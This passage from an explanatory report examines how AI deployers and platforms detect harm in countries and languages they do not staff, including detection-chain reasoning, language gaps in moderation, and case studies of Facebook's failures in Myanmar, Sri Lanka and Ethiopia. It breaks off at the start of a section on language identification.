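# How AI Deployers Detect Harm in Countries Where They Have No Staff or Expertise

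## What it takes to notice harm from a distance

Companies now offer AI assistants and AI-moderated social media in nearly every country, including many where none of their employees speak the language or follow the politics. These products sometimes contribute to harm, as when a rumour spread on a platform leads to a lynching or an assistant gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. The company can find out in several ways. Its own software may flag the content, a user may complain, a local organisation may send a warning, a tester may have found the fault before release, or a journalist may publish the story. All of these work worse at a distance, for reasons including the shortage of digital text in many languages and headquarters staff's lack of knowledge about local events, such as a recent election.

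### Deployers, incidents and unstaffed markets

A *deployer* is a company that offers users an AI system or a platform run by AI systems, whether or not it built the model. Meta is a deployer when it runs Facebook, and so is a hospital chain that offers a chatbot under its own name but rents the model from someone else. An *unstaffed market* is a country or language community where a deployer has users but no staff and no knowledge of the language or politics. A company can have an unstaffed market even in a country where it has an office. For example, it may have salespeople in Delhi but nobody who reads Santali, which several million people in eastern India speak.

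*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, distinguishes an *incident* from a *hazard*. An incident, as quoted by the research blog beSpacific, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters because a chatbot injures nobody until a person acts on its answer. A hazard is an event that could lead to such harm but has not. For example, the OECD's online monitor of AI news classifies Meta's replacement of human moderators as a hazard in its entry *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).

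A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI systems. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but easily available data covers only about 1,500 of them, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). Ten languages account for 82% of internet content, according to *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026). Even widely spoken languages can be low-resource. MediaWell's *Content Moderation in the Global South* summarises research that counts Tamil and Swahili as low-resource, though each has tens of millions of speakers. Swahili is still better supported than most African languages. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of large language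 models in which only 42 African languages appeared in any meaningful way, and only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were treated consistently.

### The detection chain

The *detection chain* is the series of steps between a harm and a company's response. In an invented example, a mother in a hill district asks an AI assistant, in her regional language, how much fever syrup to give her two-year-old. The language has one word for several sizes of spoon. The right dose is a teaspoon, but the assistant's answer amounts to a tablespoon, so the child gets three times the correct amount. Over the following weeks, other parents ask the same question and get the same answer.

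The first step is for someone to notice the harm. When a sick child gets worse after taking something an AI system recommended, the parents may not suspect the recommendation, because they already feared the child would get worse. It may take a nurse seeing her third such case to ask what the children swallowed and who recommended it.

Then someone has to submit a report. The nurse has no account with the assistant, so she persuades one of the mothers to press the thumbs-down button and type a sentence into a form with English instructions.

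Someone at the company has to understand that sentence. Translation software turns it into "the spoon is bad", a reviewer on another continent files it with the complaints about odd phrasing, and most such cases would go no further.

If the reviewer recognizes the problem, the report must still reach someone with the authority to change how the assistant answers dosing questions. That person must then correct the answer and warn the parents who received it, but may instead decide that the fix can wait for the next model because the language has so few users.

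The whole chain is less reliable than any single step. If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, and they succeed or fail independently, the chain works about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Perfect translation alone would raise that to only 41%. Independence is also a doubtful assumption in a market without staff, where the lack of local people weakens several steps at once.

Many deployers try to shorten the chain with a *classifier*, a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule. A classifier's *recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose an assistant gave 100 dangerous dosing answers, and the classifier flagged 50 answers, 40 of which were dangerous. Its recall is 40% and its precision is 80%. *Time to detection* measures the company as a whole. If the first bad answer went out on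 1 March and the company recognised the problem on 12 April, the time to detection was 42 days.

Precision is easy to measure, because a person who reads the language can check 50 flagged answers in an afternoon. Recall is much harder, because the 60 missed answers are among the conversations that nobody flagged. If there were 200,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, half of one dangerous answer. A deployer with no reader of the language has no sound way to check either figure, and may never learn when the harm began.

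### Public posts and private conversations

When a rumour appears on a public platform, neighbours, rivals, reporters and researchers can all see the post, and any of them can report it or copy it to someone who will. This offers some protection even when the platform's reviewers understand nothing. Global Voices retells the account of a former moderator who had to decide on videos he could not understand. If the pictures looked harmless and nobody had reported the video, he usually left it up; if many people had reported it, he took it down. But relying on viewers' reports lets an organised group remove an innocent video, and a vicious one that pleases everyone who watches it will stay up.

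A conversation with an AI assistant is visible only to the user and the company's systems. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists several detection methods: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, human review, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files), user reports and notices from outside. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar combination for its assistant Claude: specialised Claude models check for particular kinds of violation during the conversation, and users can report content. Classifiers have to handle the language the user writes in, whereas hash-matching works equally well in any language. Outsiders can send a notice only if they learn what the assistant told someone else.

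Detecting harm from an assistant therefore depends heavily on the user, who asked the question because they did not know the answer. The mother in the invented case has no reason to complain until she connects the syrup with the illness, and the nurse who makes the connection cannot see the conversation. Public platforms and assistants do not differ completely in this respect, since people post screenshots of strange chatbot answers, and a closed group on a messaging app has few more witnesses than a chatbot does. But a company that learned to find harm on a public platform will have relied on bystanders, perhaps more than it realises, and an assistant has far fewer of them.

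### Where the users are, and where the staff are

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has the most complete figures on AI use by country. It uses the company's own usage data to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
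| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |

The North has higher rates of use, and the gap is growing, but most users live in the South. The figures for early 2026 are consistent only if about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South (0.2 × 27.5 + 0.8 × 15.4 = 17.8), which puts roughly seven in ten of the world's users there. A South that large must include China, where domestic companies serve most users in their own language, so the share using an assistant from a distant company is smaller, though it is still a lot of people.

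ChatGPT, which does not operate in China, shows a similar pattern. More than half of its active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and the number of users has grown fastest, in percentage terms, in Africa and Asia. Percentage growth can look high where there were few users to begin with. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have increased their share the most since July 2023. OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. By November, India was ChatGPT's largest market and had twice as many users as in January, according to an executive quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), who gave no new total.

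AI companies tend to place staff in a country after people there are already using their products. India was already the second-largest market for Claude when Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence* says that one executive, based in Paris, is responsible for France, Italy, Iberia, the Middle East and Africa. That is a commercial post, so it is only a rough guide to where the people who handle safety reports work.

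The European Union has better data on human reviewers and the languages they read, because its Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish it. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses those disclosures to compare the number of moderators in each language with the volume of posts. Millions of EU-based users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages that no moderator on their platform covers. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic get proportionally fewer moderators on every platform studied. All three languages have plenty of digital text, so scarce data cannot be the whole explanation. English is not a benchmark for adequate coverage either. X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, but the researchers warn, according to The Media Leader, that this figure is little help in judging whether 27 is enough. These findings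 cover only users in the EU, where the law gives companies a reason to hire moderators.

Language coverage is harder to establish for AI models. Peppin and colleagues note that developers do not usually list the languages a model supports. The word "supports" is also ambiguous. Most models learn fragments of many languages from web text, but that does not mean anyone has tested their safety in those languages.

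### Why reading the language is not enough

The Kinyarwanda word *inyenzi* means cockroach. In the 1960s it also became a name for Tutsi guerrillas, and by 1993 the extremist newspaper *Kangura* was using it as a slur for Tutsi in general. During the genocide that began in April 1994, broadcasters on Rwandan radio used it for the people they were urging listeners to kill. A dictionary would give only the literal meaning. A classifier trained on newspapers from 1993 could have learned the slur, but how dangerous the word was in a given week depended on events outside the text, such as whether militias were already manning roadblocks. Software can also miss much simpler meanings. The *Series Editor's Preface* to a Cambridge University Press book recounts that Facebook's translation tool once turned a Burmese call to kill all "kalars", a slur aimed largely at Muslims, into a sentence about a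 rainbow.

Moderators also need to know the place a post comes from. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a research and advocacy group in Washington, found that the moderators responsible for North African Arabic oversee posts from the whole Arab world and often have to judge dialects they do not understand. Swahili speakers in different countries can mostly read each other's posts, but a Kenyan moderator who understands the words of a Tanzanian post may still not know which politician a nickname refers to, or that the police arrested that politician yesterday. KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms* describes three approaches. Meta applies one global policy. TikTok tries to take local culture into account, but relies mainly on Kenyan moderators. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, employs native moderators from each country it covers.

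### Two starting points

Some people who work on these problems think companies are bound to miss most harm outside the West because of how the system is set up. Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher, makes this argument about AI safety work in general. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) writes that government institutes test whether models can deceive people or help with weapons and cyberattacks, while much of the harm in Africa comes from how ordinary systems interact with local institutions. A model can pass every such test and still be dangerous in a language that nobody tested. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel, which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The usual remedies also work less well outside the West, because a published risk report changes little without courts, regulators and a press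 strong enough to act on it.

*Think Outside the Data* (2025) adds a commercial explanation, based on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Companies keep their user data to themselves, which stops outsiders from building better tools, and they invest little in moderation where profits are low. According to the study, more data alone would not fix this, because the standard methods suit English and work poorly on *code-mixing*, the use of two or more languages or scripts in one message. The interviews can show how the neglect comes about, but not how much harm goes unseen as a result.

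Others think improvements in the technology are making this complaint outdated. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages, and that they can interpret regional code words and fast-changing slang. RTÉ reported in March 2026 that Meta expects to rely less on outside moderation firms as a result. Evidence from outside Meta also shows that the gap between languages has narrowed in some cases. Microsoft reports that accuracy in Japanese on a broad test of knowledge rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and that on a harder version GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Human moderators, meanwhile, often have to guess at what is said in videos in languages they don't know, so a model that half understands the speech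 may well do better.

Results in Japanese may not carry over to languages with less digital text, and a knowledge test does not measure how well a model spots incitement. Meta does not break down its published results by language, including the 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The two per cent of people online who are not covered also number more than 100 million, and a Hausa speaker who knows some English may count as covered while posting only in Hausa.

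Native speakers could settle part of the dispute by measuring recall in each language. The other part is mostly about whether an alert reaches someone with authority, and whether that person thinks a small and unprofitable market is worth the trouble. In the invented case, a monitor that caught and understood every dangerous answer would guarantee the first three steps of the chain, but those last two steps could still fail, so the chain's chance of working would rise from one in three to about two in three (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

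## How Facebook missed the warnings in Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

Activists and researchers warned Facebook staff about the danger in Myanmar every year from 2012 to 2017, several times in person at headquarters. A common explanation for the company's failure there is that nobody at Facebook knew what was going on. Its managers were in California and hardly any of its reviewers read Burmese, but the warnings did reach the company, so detection failed at a later step.

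The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a largely Buddhist country that denies most of them citizenship. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 people into Bangladesh. For years before that, Facebook users had been calling the Rohingya dogs and invaders. Parts of this history were repeated in Sri Lanka in 2018 and in Ethiopia from 2020, though Facebook did not always miss the warnings at the same stage.

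### A country that came online through one app

Only 1.1% of Myanmar's people used the internet in 2012, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The next year the government let foreign companies into the phone market, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used nothing else online. By 2018 Facebook had about 18 million active users in Myanmar and no employees there.

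Facebook later paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to study its effects on Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes phone shops that set up customers' Facebook accounts and kept the passwords. After decades of censorship, most users had little practice in judging what they read online. They also tended to share posts by copying and pasting the text instead of pressing the share button, so removing the original left the copies in place.

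### Five years of warnings

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) gives a long list of warnings, which it put together from interviews with activists, a briefing two of them wrote and published accounts. The main ones were:

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | Htaike Htaike Aung, of the Burmese technology charity MIDO, raises hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Baku |
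| October 2013 | She raises it again with several policy executives in Bali |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a filmmaker studying hate speech in Myanmar, meets Facebook's vice-president for communications and public policy in California |
| March 2014 | Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, describes doctored photos and dehumanising posts to six employees on a call |
| July 2014 | Aid and charity workers warn of rising tension in the city of Mandalay, days before riots there |
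| March 2015 | Schissler speaks at headquarters. An employee asks whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide, and he answers that it could |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, says at headquarters that Facebook could become what radio was in Rwanda |
| September 2015 | Local groups tell a senior representative that Facebook is not enforcing its rules in Myanmar |
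| November 2016 | During an army crackdown on the Rohingya, a local activist warns a senior representative of mass violence |
| January 2017 | Madden and two others tell staff that the process for finding and removing dangerous posts does not work |
| June 2017 | Victoire Rio, who worked with the local groups, asks a visiting delegation for a better way to escalate urgent reports |

Most of this account comes from the people who gave the warnings, who have an interest in showing that they were right. But Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for the region, who attended Madden's 2015 talk, later acknowledged to Reuters that the company had been too slow to respond to concerns from civil society and academics.

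Callan's warning reached a vice-president, which is further than most reports ever get. After the meetings, the vice-president put Callan in touch with internet.org, Facebook's project for bringing developing countries online, and with two other officials, one of whom worked with outside groups on hate speech. Callan said none of them could deal with the actual problem. Madden, quoted by Amnesty International, explained that the company saw Myanmar as a huge opportunity to gain users.

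In April 2014 Facebook staff and activists began planning a local version of the reporting tool, and set up a private Facebook group to continue the discussion. The activists had no other way to report an emergency, so they started using the group as a hotline. That July a false story spread, on Facebook and elsewhere, that Muslims in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist woman. Members of the group warned the company and heard nothing. A Buddhist man and a Muslim man died in the riots that followed. On the third day the government blocked Facebook. Schissler asked a contact at the company about the block and got an answer immediately.

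Perhaps the two messages went to different people. Still, a company can see a block in its own traffic figures even if none of its staff read Burmese, whereas someone has to be convinced by a warning about a rumour.

Myanmar's government also had trouble reaching Facebook. It asked Chris Tun, then a consultant at Deloitte, to contact the company about the riots, and at first he could not get through. Facebook eventually agreed to act on false news that officials reported by email, but Tun told Reuters that they had to translate the posts into English themselves. Through this arrangement, Facebook also gave direct access to a state whose army was later behind much of the propaganda.

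### Who could read Burmese

Facebook has never published a full record of how many reviewers it had for Myanmar over time. The figures below come from employees' messages and other reporting by Reuters, and from Facebook itself, including *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, a post by one of its policy managers (Warofka, 2018).

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Active users | Source |
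|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1, a contractor in Dublin | | Reuters |
| Early 2015 | 2 | | Reuters |
| Later in 2015 | About 4, in Dublin and Manila | 7.3 million | Reuters |
| 2016 | No figure published | | |
| 2017 | Never disclosed | | Amnesty International |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | Reuters |
| November 2018 | 99 | About 20 million | Warofka; BSR for users |

In 2015 there was one reviewer for every 1.8 million users, and by the end of 2018 there was one for every 200,000. The table has no figures for the two years that matter most, and Facebook did not supply them when it had the chance. In 2018 an official told Reuters that the total number of Burmese speakers working for the company was "impossible to know", and added that it was not enough.

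Most of the reviewers worked for Accenture, a consulting firm, on a contract code-named Project Honey Badger. It began in Manila, where at first nobody spoke Burmese and English speakers handled the posts from Myanmar. One of them said that when possible hate speech came up, the team would say they did not know the language and leave Facebook to solve it. The project had moved to Kuala Lumpur by 2016 because Burmese speakers were easier to recruit there.

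Former reviewers said they worked through a queue of posts, mostly ones that users had reported, rather than searching for hate speech themselves. They sometimes had only a few seconds for each post and were trained to leave it up when in doubt. A reviewer who cannot read a post is always in doubt, so a company that follows this rule leaves more posts online in languages it understands poorly.

### A font, a rulebook and a reporting form

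Software could not make up for the lack of Burmese readers, partly because most people in Myanmar used a local font called Zawgyi. Computers store each character as a number, and nearly every country uses an international standard, Unicode, to decide which number represents which character. Zawgyi uses many of those numbers for different shapes and stores some characters in a different order. For example, the Burmese vowel sign for *e* appears to the left of its consonant, and Zawgyi stores the vowel first, while Unicode stores the consonant first.

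Two people can therefore type the same word and see the same thing on their screens, but produce two different strings. A blocklist that contains a slur in Unicode will miss it in Zawgyi. A classifier trained on one encoding will not be able to process posts in the other unless another program first detects the encoding and converts the text. Zawgyi also uses numbers that Unicode reserves for other languages of Myanmar, such as Shan and Mon, which makes those languages even harder to support. Warofka writes that the lack of a single standard made bad content harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report.

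The font explains why automation worked poorly, but people who knew Burmese could still read the posts. Language was also a barrier to reporting abuse. In the early years users could post in Burmese, but Facebook's interface, including the reporting form, was in English. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook agreed to translate its rules, and a senior representative came to Myanmar to launch the Burmese version in September 2015. Volunteers helped translate the interface.

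Even experts had trouble filling in the form correctly. Someone posted a photo of an aid worker in Rakhine State with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Activists in the private group reported the photo, and Facebook answered that it did not break the rules. The activists kept complaining for six weeks before an employee explained that they should have reported the comment above the photo instead. By then users had shared the post 229 times.

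One measure Facebook took against hate speech may have helped spread it. After Mandalay, the company supported a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", with a set of stickers that users could place on hateful posts. An activist who worked on the campaign told Amnesty International that Facebook's ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed the post to more people.

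### The messages of September 2017

In early September 2017, while Myanmar's army was burning Rohingya villages, two chain messages spread across the country on Facebook Messenger. One told Buddhists that Muslims were planning attacks on 11 September, and the other told Muslims to expect attacks by Buddhist nationalists on the same day.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the news site Vox the following April that the company's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Phandeeyar and five other groups in Myanmar replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." They had found the messages themselves and emailed people they knew at Facebook on 9 September, after the messages had been circulating widely for three days. The groups blamed the messages for widespread fear and at least three violent incidents. The thousands of people who received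 the messages could not report them to Facebook because Messenger in Myanmar had no button for doing so.

According to the letter, detection took at least three days, and would have taken longer if a few volunteers had not had the right email addresses. The groups asked for a proper emergency channel and complained that Facebook relied too much on outsiders. BSR heard the same from people it interviewed, one of whom felt that Facebook had outsourced the job to organisations without the resources to do it.

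Zuckerberg apologised. The company said it had hired dozens more Burmese reviewers, and it added a way to report messages in Messenger. One of BSR's interviewees said that after four years of appeals, Facebook took real action only once the letter attracted attention.

### What Facebook knew

Facebook's executives had heard many times that these countries were in danger. But they could not have known about most of the individual posts calling for murder, because hardly anyone who worked for them could read them. Better detection software would have helped with the posts, but it would not have made executives act on warnings they had already heard.

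After Mandalay, the warnings about Myanmar were no longer only predictions. This weakens a possible defense of Facebook, which is that it hears dire predictions from many countries, most of them don't come true, and the Myanmar warnings look prophetic because of what happened next. The defense still has some merit, since Madden himself told Amnesty International that people at Facebook did not seem to appreciate the political situation. Facebook also made some effort, translating its rules, hiring a few more reviewers and sending a senior representative to Myanmar at least three times in 2016.

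Acting on the warnings would also have been cheap. According to Reuters, reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so a hundred would have cost at most $1.2 million a year in wages (100 × $1,000 × 12). Managers, offices and Accenture's fee would have raised the total, perhaps several times over, but Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. Reviewers were not especially hard to find either, since their number rose from about 60 to 99 in the five months after June 2018.

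### Three investigations

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) quotes the mission's account of trying to get a Facebook post removed. The post called a human rights defender a Muslim "national traitor" for supposedly helping the mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and commenters urged others to find and kill him. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it had examined the post and found no violation. An email to an official Facebook address got no answer. The post came down several weeks later with help from a contact inside the company, but months after that the mission could still find at least 16 copies.

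In this case, Facebook received the report four times and gave the wrong answer each time, so the process failed when reviewers had to understand the content. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers could not read the post or never looked at the comments. Local people told BSR they wanted reviewers to see a whole comment thread instead of one item at a time, which would have helped here and with the aid worker's photo.

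The mission's August 2018 report called social media's role "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months (Euronews, 2018). Facebook admitted the same day that it had been too slow to act, according to *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) on the international law blog Opinio Juris. That month Facebook also banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and removed 18 accounts and 52 pages.

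BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice that summer and consulted about 60 people there. Most thought Facebook's rules were reasonable but poorly enforced. BSR recommended a team with real knowledge of the country, though it was less sure where the team should be based. Most of the people it consulted wanted staff in Myanmar. Others feared that the government could threaten local employees to get posts removed or obtain users' data. BSR doubted that Facebook could have banned the generals if its employees had been within their reach. Having no local office may therefore be sensible in some countries, as long as the company employs people elsewhere who know the country.

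BSR and Amnesty International disagree about how much responsibility Facebook bears. Both apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help repair it, while one that is only linked to the harm through its products should use whatever influence it has over the wrongdoer. BSR judged that Facebook was only linked to hate speech and violence, because users wrote the posts and broke the company's rules. Amnesty concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed", because its software promoted hateful posts to keep people on the site. It therefore says Meta owes the Rohingya a remedy. Refugee groups had asked Meta for $1 million for education in the camps, and Meta refused.

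Much of Amnesty's evidence about the software comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Most of them date from after 2017. The clearest earlier evidence is from 2016, when company researchers found that recommendations accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups in Germany. It is reasonable to suppose that the same software behaved similarly in Myanmar, but nobody outside the company has been able to measure this. Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its systems amplifying hatred of the Rohingya, and Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits. BSR had editorial control over its work, but Facebook paid for it, and most of the analysis concerns future risks.

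### How much of the violence came from Facebook

People also disagree about how much Facebook contributed to the killing. In March 2018 the chair of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar said social media had played a "determining role", as Time reported. The mission's report five months later used the milder word "significant" and called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. In its detailed findings, the mission attributed most of the crimes to the army and forces it controlled, and described an "apparent link" between hate speech and outbreaks of violence.

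There are good reasons for the caution. Riots in Rakhine State killed at least 80 people in June 2012, when about one person in a hundred used the internet. Facebook did not create the hatred, and mass violence was possible without Facebook. Amnesty says the platform was prominent in the 2012 violence too. That is hard to reconcile with so few users, though a rumour can start on one phone and spread by word of mouth.

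The 2014 riots in Mandalay are the clearer case of posts causing violence, since a particular false story spread and people rioted over it within days. The effect of posts in 2017 is harder to judge, because soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing. The posts may have had more influence on other people, by making them willing to help or to look away.

In 2024, UN investigators published a study of 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. According to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), they concluded that coordinated campaigns had set out to dehumanise the Rohingya and spread false stories about them. Such campaigns may change few minds, so the size of Facebook's contribution remains unknown. But a real chance of contributing to mass killing is reason enough for a company to act on a warning, even if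 it doesn't know how much it is contributing.

### What Facebook changed, and whether it lasted

Warofka agreed, on the company's behalf, that before 2018 it had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. Besides the 99 reviewers, he said, Facebook now had a dedicated team for Myanmar, a rule against false stories that could lead to imminent violence, and software that limited the spread of violent posts while they waited for review. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users as an interface language and began building font converters. It also began alerting civil society groups when it removed posts that threatened violence, according to a company update quoted by Global Voices. From 2020 it gave UN investigators data it had preserved from the accounts it banned.

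Facebook's main evidence of improvement was the share of removed hate speech that it had found before any user reported it. This share rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items in Myanmar. Its own systems found roughly 40,000 of these, a real change from a process that had depended almost entirely on users. But this share doesn't measure what fraction of all hate speech Facebook caught, and it would also rise if users gave up reporting.

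In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims in Myanmar that were still online, some after six years. According to an internal document from July 2019, which Amnesty International quotes, Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech. That is very low recall, but the estimate covers the whole platform and may be wrong for Myanmar, where the company was by then making a special effort.

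Human Rights Myanmar, a local advocacy group, ran a more recent test between August 2025 and July 2026. It collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged international law would allow or require a state to restrict. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The group watched each post for a month, used ordinary accounts to report those that were still up, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
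|---|---|---|
| After one month, before any report by the group | 132 | 100 |
| After its reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

The first row is much better than anything recorded before 2018, although some users may have deleted their own posts. The reporting tool did much worse. Many of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and the group wondered whether Facebook was closing old cases automatically but could not establish this. The posts were not a random sample, and they exclude the most dangerous ones, which the group reported at once. Even so, a user in Myanmar who reported a hateful post that had survived its first month had a 3% chance of success, which is probably similar to the UN mission's experience.

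Facebook may also have reversed some of its earlier progress. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would remove less and focus its automated systems on illegal and severe content. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to Human Rights Myanmar. Facebook does not publish these figures by country, so nobody outside the company can tell how the change affected Myanmar.

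### Sri Lanka, 2018

Facebook hired the consultancy Article One after anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in March 2018. Most of the local groups that spoke to Article One said they began trying to contact Facebook about abuse on its platform in 2009, the year the country's civil war ended. In *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018), they describe nine years of direct calls to the company and public reports linking the platform to violence.

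The riots in Kandy district followed weeks of rumours. One was that a Muslim restaurant owner was putting sterilisation pills in his customers' food, and he was physically harmed as a result. Facebook users also called in Sinhala, the majority language, for the killing of all Muslims, including infants. The New York Times reported that April that researchers in Colombo had flagged such material with Facebook's standard tool, and that Facebook had answered nearly every report by saying the content did not violate its standards. The researchers and government officials had asked for a direct line to the company, but Facebook had told them the tool was enough.

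The government then blocked social media. The groups repeatedly told Article One that Facebook had been largely unresponsive until then, much as Schissler had found in Mandalay four years earlier. The assessment calls these recollections allegations, but it also concludes that Facebook's response was slow and at times insufficient.

As in Myanmar, people noticed the posts and reported them. The process failed when the reports reached reviewers at Facebook, which had little knowledge of the language or culture. Groups that tried to escalate past the reviewers could not get an answer from anyone with authority. After nine years of requests, Facebook made several changes in about six months. By September 2018 it had a policy manager for Sri Lanka, 57 moderators covering the country, and better software for detecting hate speech in Sinhala.

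Article One went slightly further than BSR on causation. It found that the platform had helped spread rumours and hate speech, which "may have led" to violence. It also found that ranking software designed to drive engagement, since phased out, had potentially made matters worse. Facebook published the assessment in May 2020 with an apology.

### Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

By the time war broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray, Facebook already knew of the danger from its experience in Myanmar and Sri Lanka. It placed Ethiopia in its highest tier of countries at risk. Yet the documents that Haugen disclosed show that in 2020 the company had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages, so the automatic part of the first step did not exist for tens of millions of people.

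An internal report by Facebook's own staff in March 2021 described armed groups in Ethiopia using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities, and warned that the company's current measures were not enough. The warnings in Myanmar had come from outsiders, whom an executive could misunderstand or put off, but this one came from employees whose job was to find such problems, in a format their managers were used to reading.

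When journalists published the documents that October, Facebook said it had spent two years adding staff with local expertise and expanding its capacity to review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also said it now had software to detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo.

That same month, posts about Meareg Amare began to appear. He was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the neighbouring Amhara region. A page with tens of thousands of followers published his name and photo and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. Commenters called for violence against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts to Facebook several times. On 3 November 2021, gunmen followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

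According to his son, Facebook replied on 11 November, eight days after the killing, that one of the posts had broken its rules. Another was still online more than a year later. A person or software at Facebook did reach the right decision on at least one report, but only after he had been killed. Organisations with a priority channel to Facebook also complained of long delays in Ethiopia, so a better-connected family might not have received a faster response.

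In December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in the High Court in Nairobi, the city where a contractor's staff reviewed posts from much of East Africa. Fisseha Tekle, a researcher on Ethiopia at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, joined the case. They want the court to make Meta hire more moderators for the region, stop its software from promoting incitement, and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. Meta says its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, that it invests heavily in enforcing them, and that it employs people with local knowledge to do so.

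Meta also argued that a Kenyan court had no power to try an American company over these events. The High Court ruled on 3 April 2025 that it could hear the case. It did not decide whether Meta shares responsibility for the professor's death. To show that it does, the professor's son would need evidence that the posts led the gunmen to his father and that a prompt answer to the son's reports would have stopped them.

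## Automated monitoring of public posts in many languages

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that Twitter's users posted 375 million public tweets on 21 September 2022. No company could pay people to read that much, so software checks every post first and selects a small share for closer attention. A program identifies the post's language and may translate it, then a classifier scores it. Posts that score above a set threshold join a queue, where a reviewer decides whether to remove them, limit their spread or leave them alone. Platforms also let software remove some posts without a reviewer.

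No one reviews a post that misses the queue unless a user reports it. In languages the software handles badly, posts can miss the queue for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the classifier.

### Identifying the language

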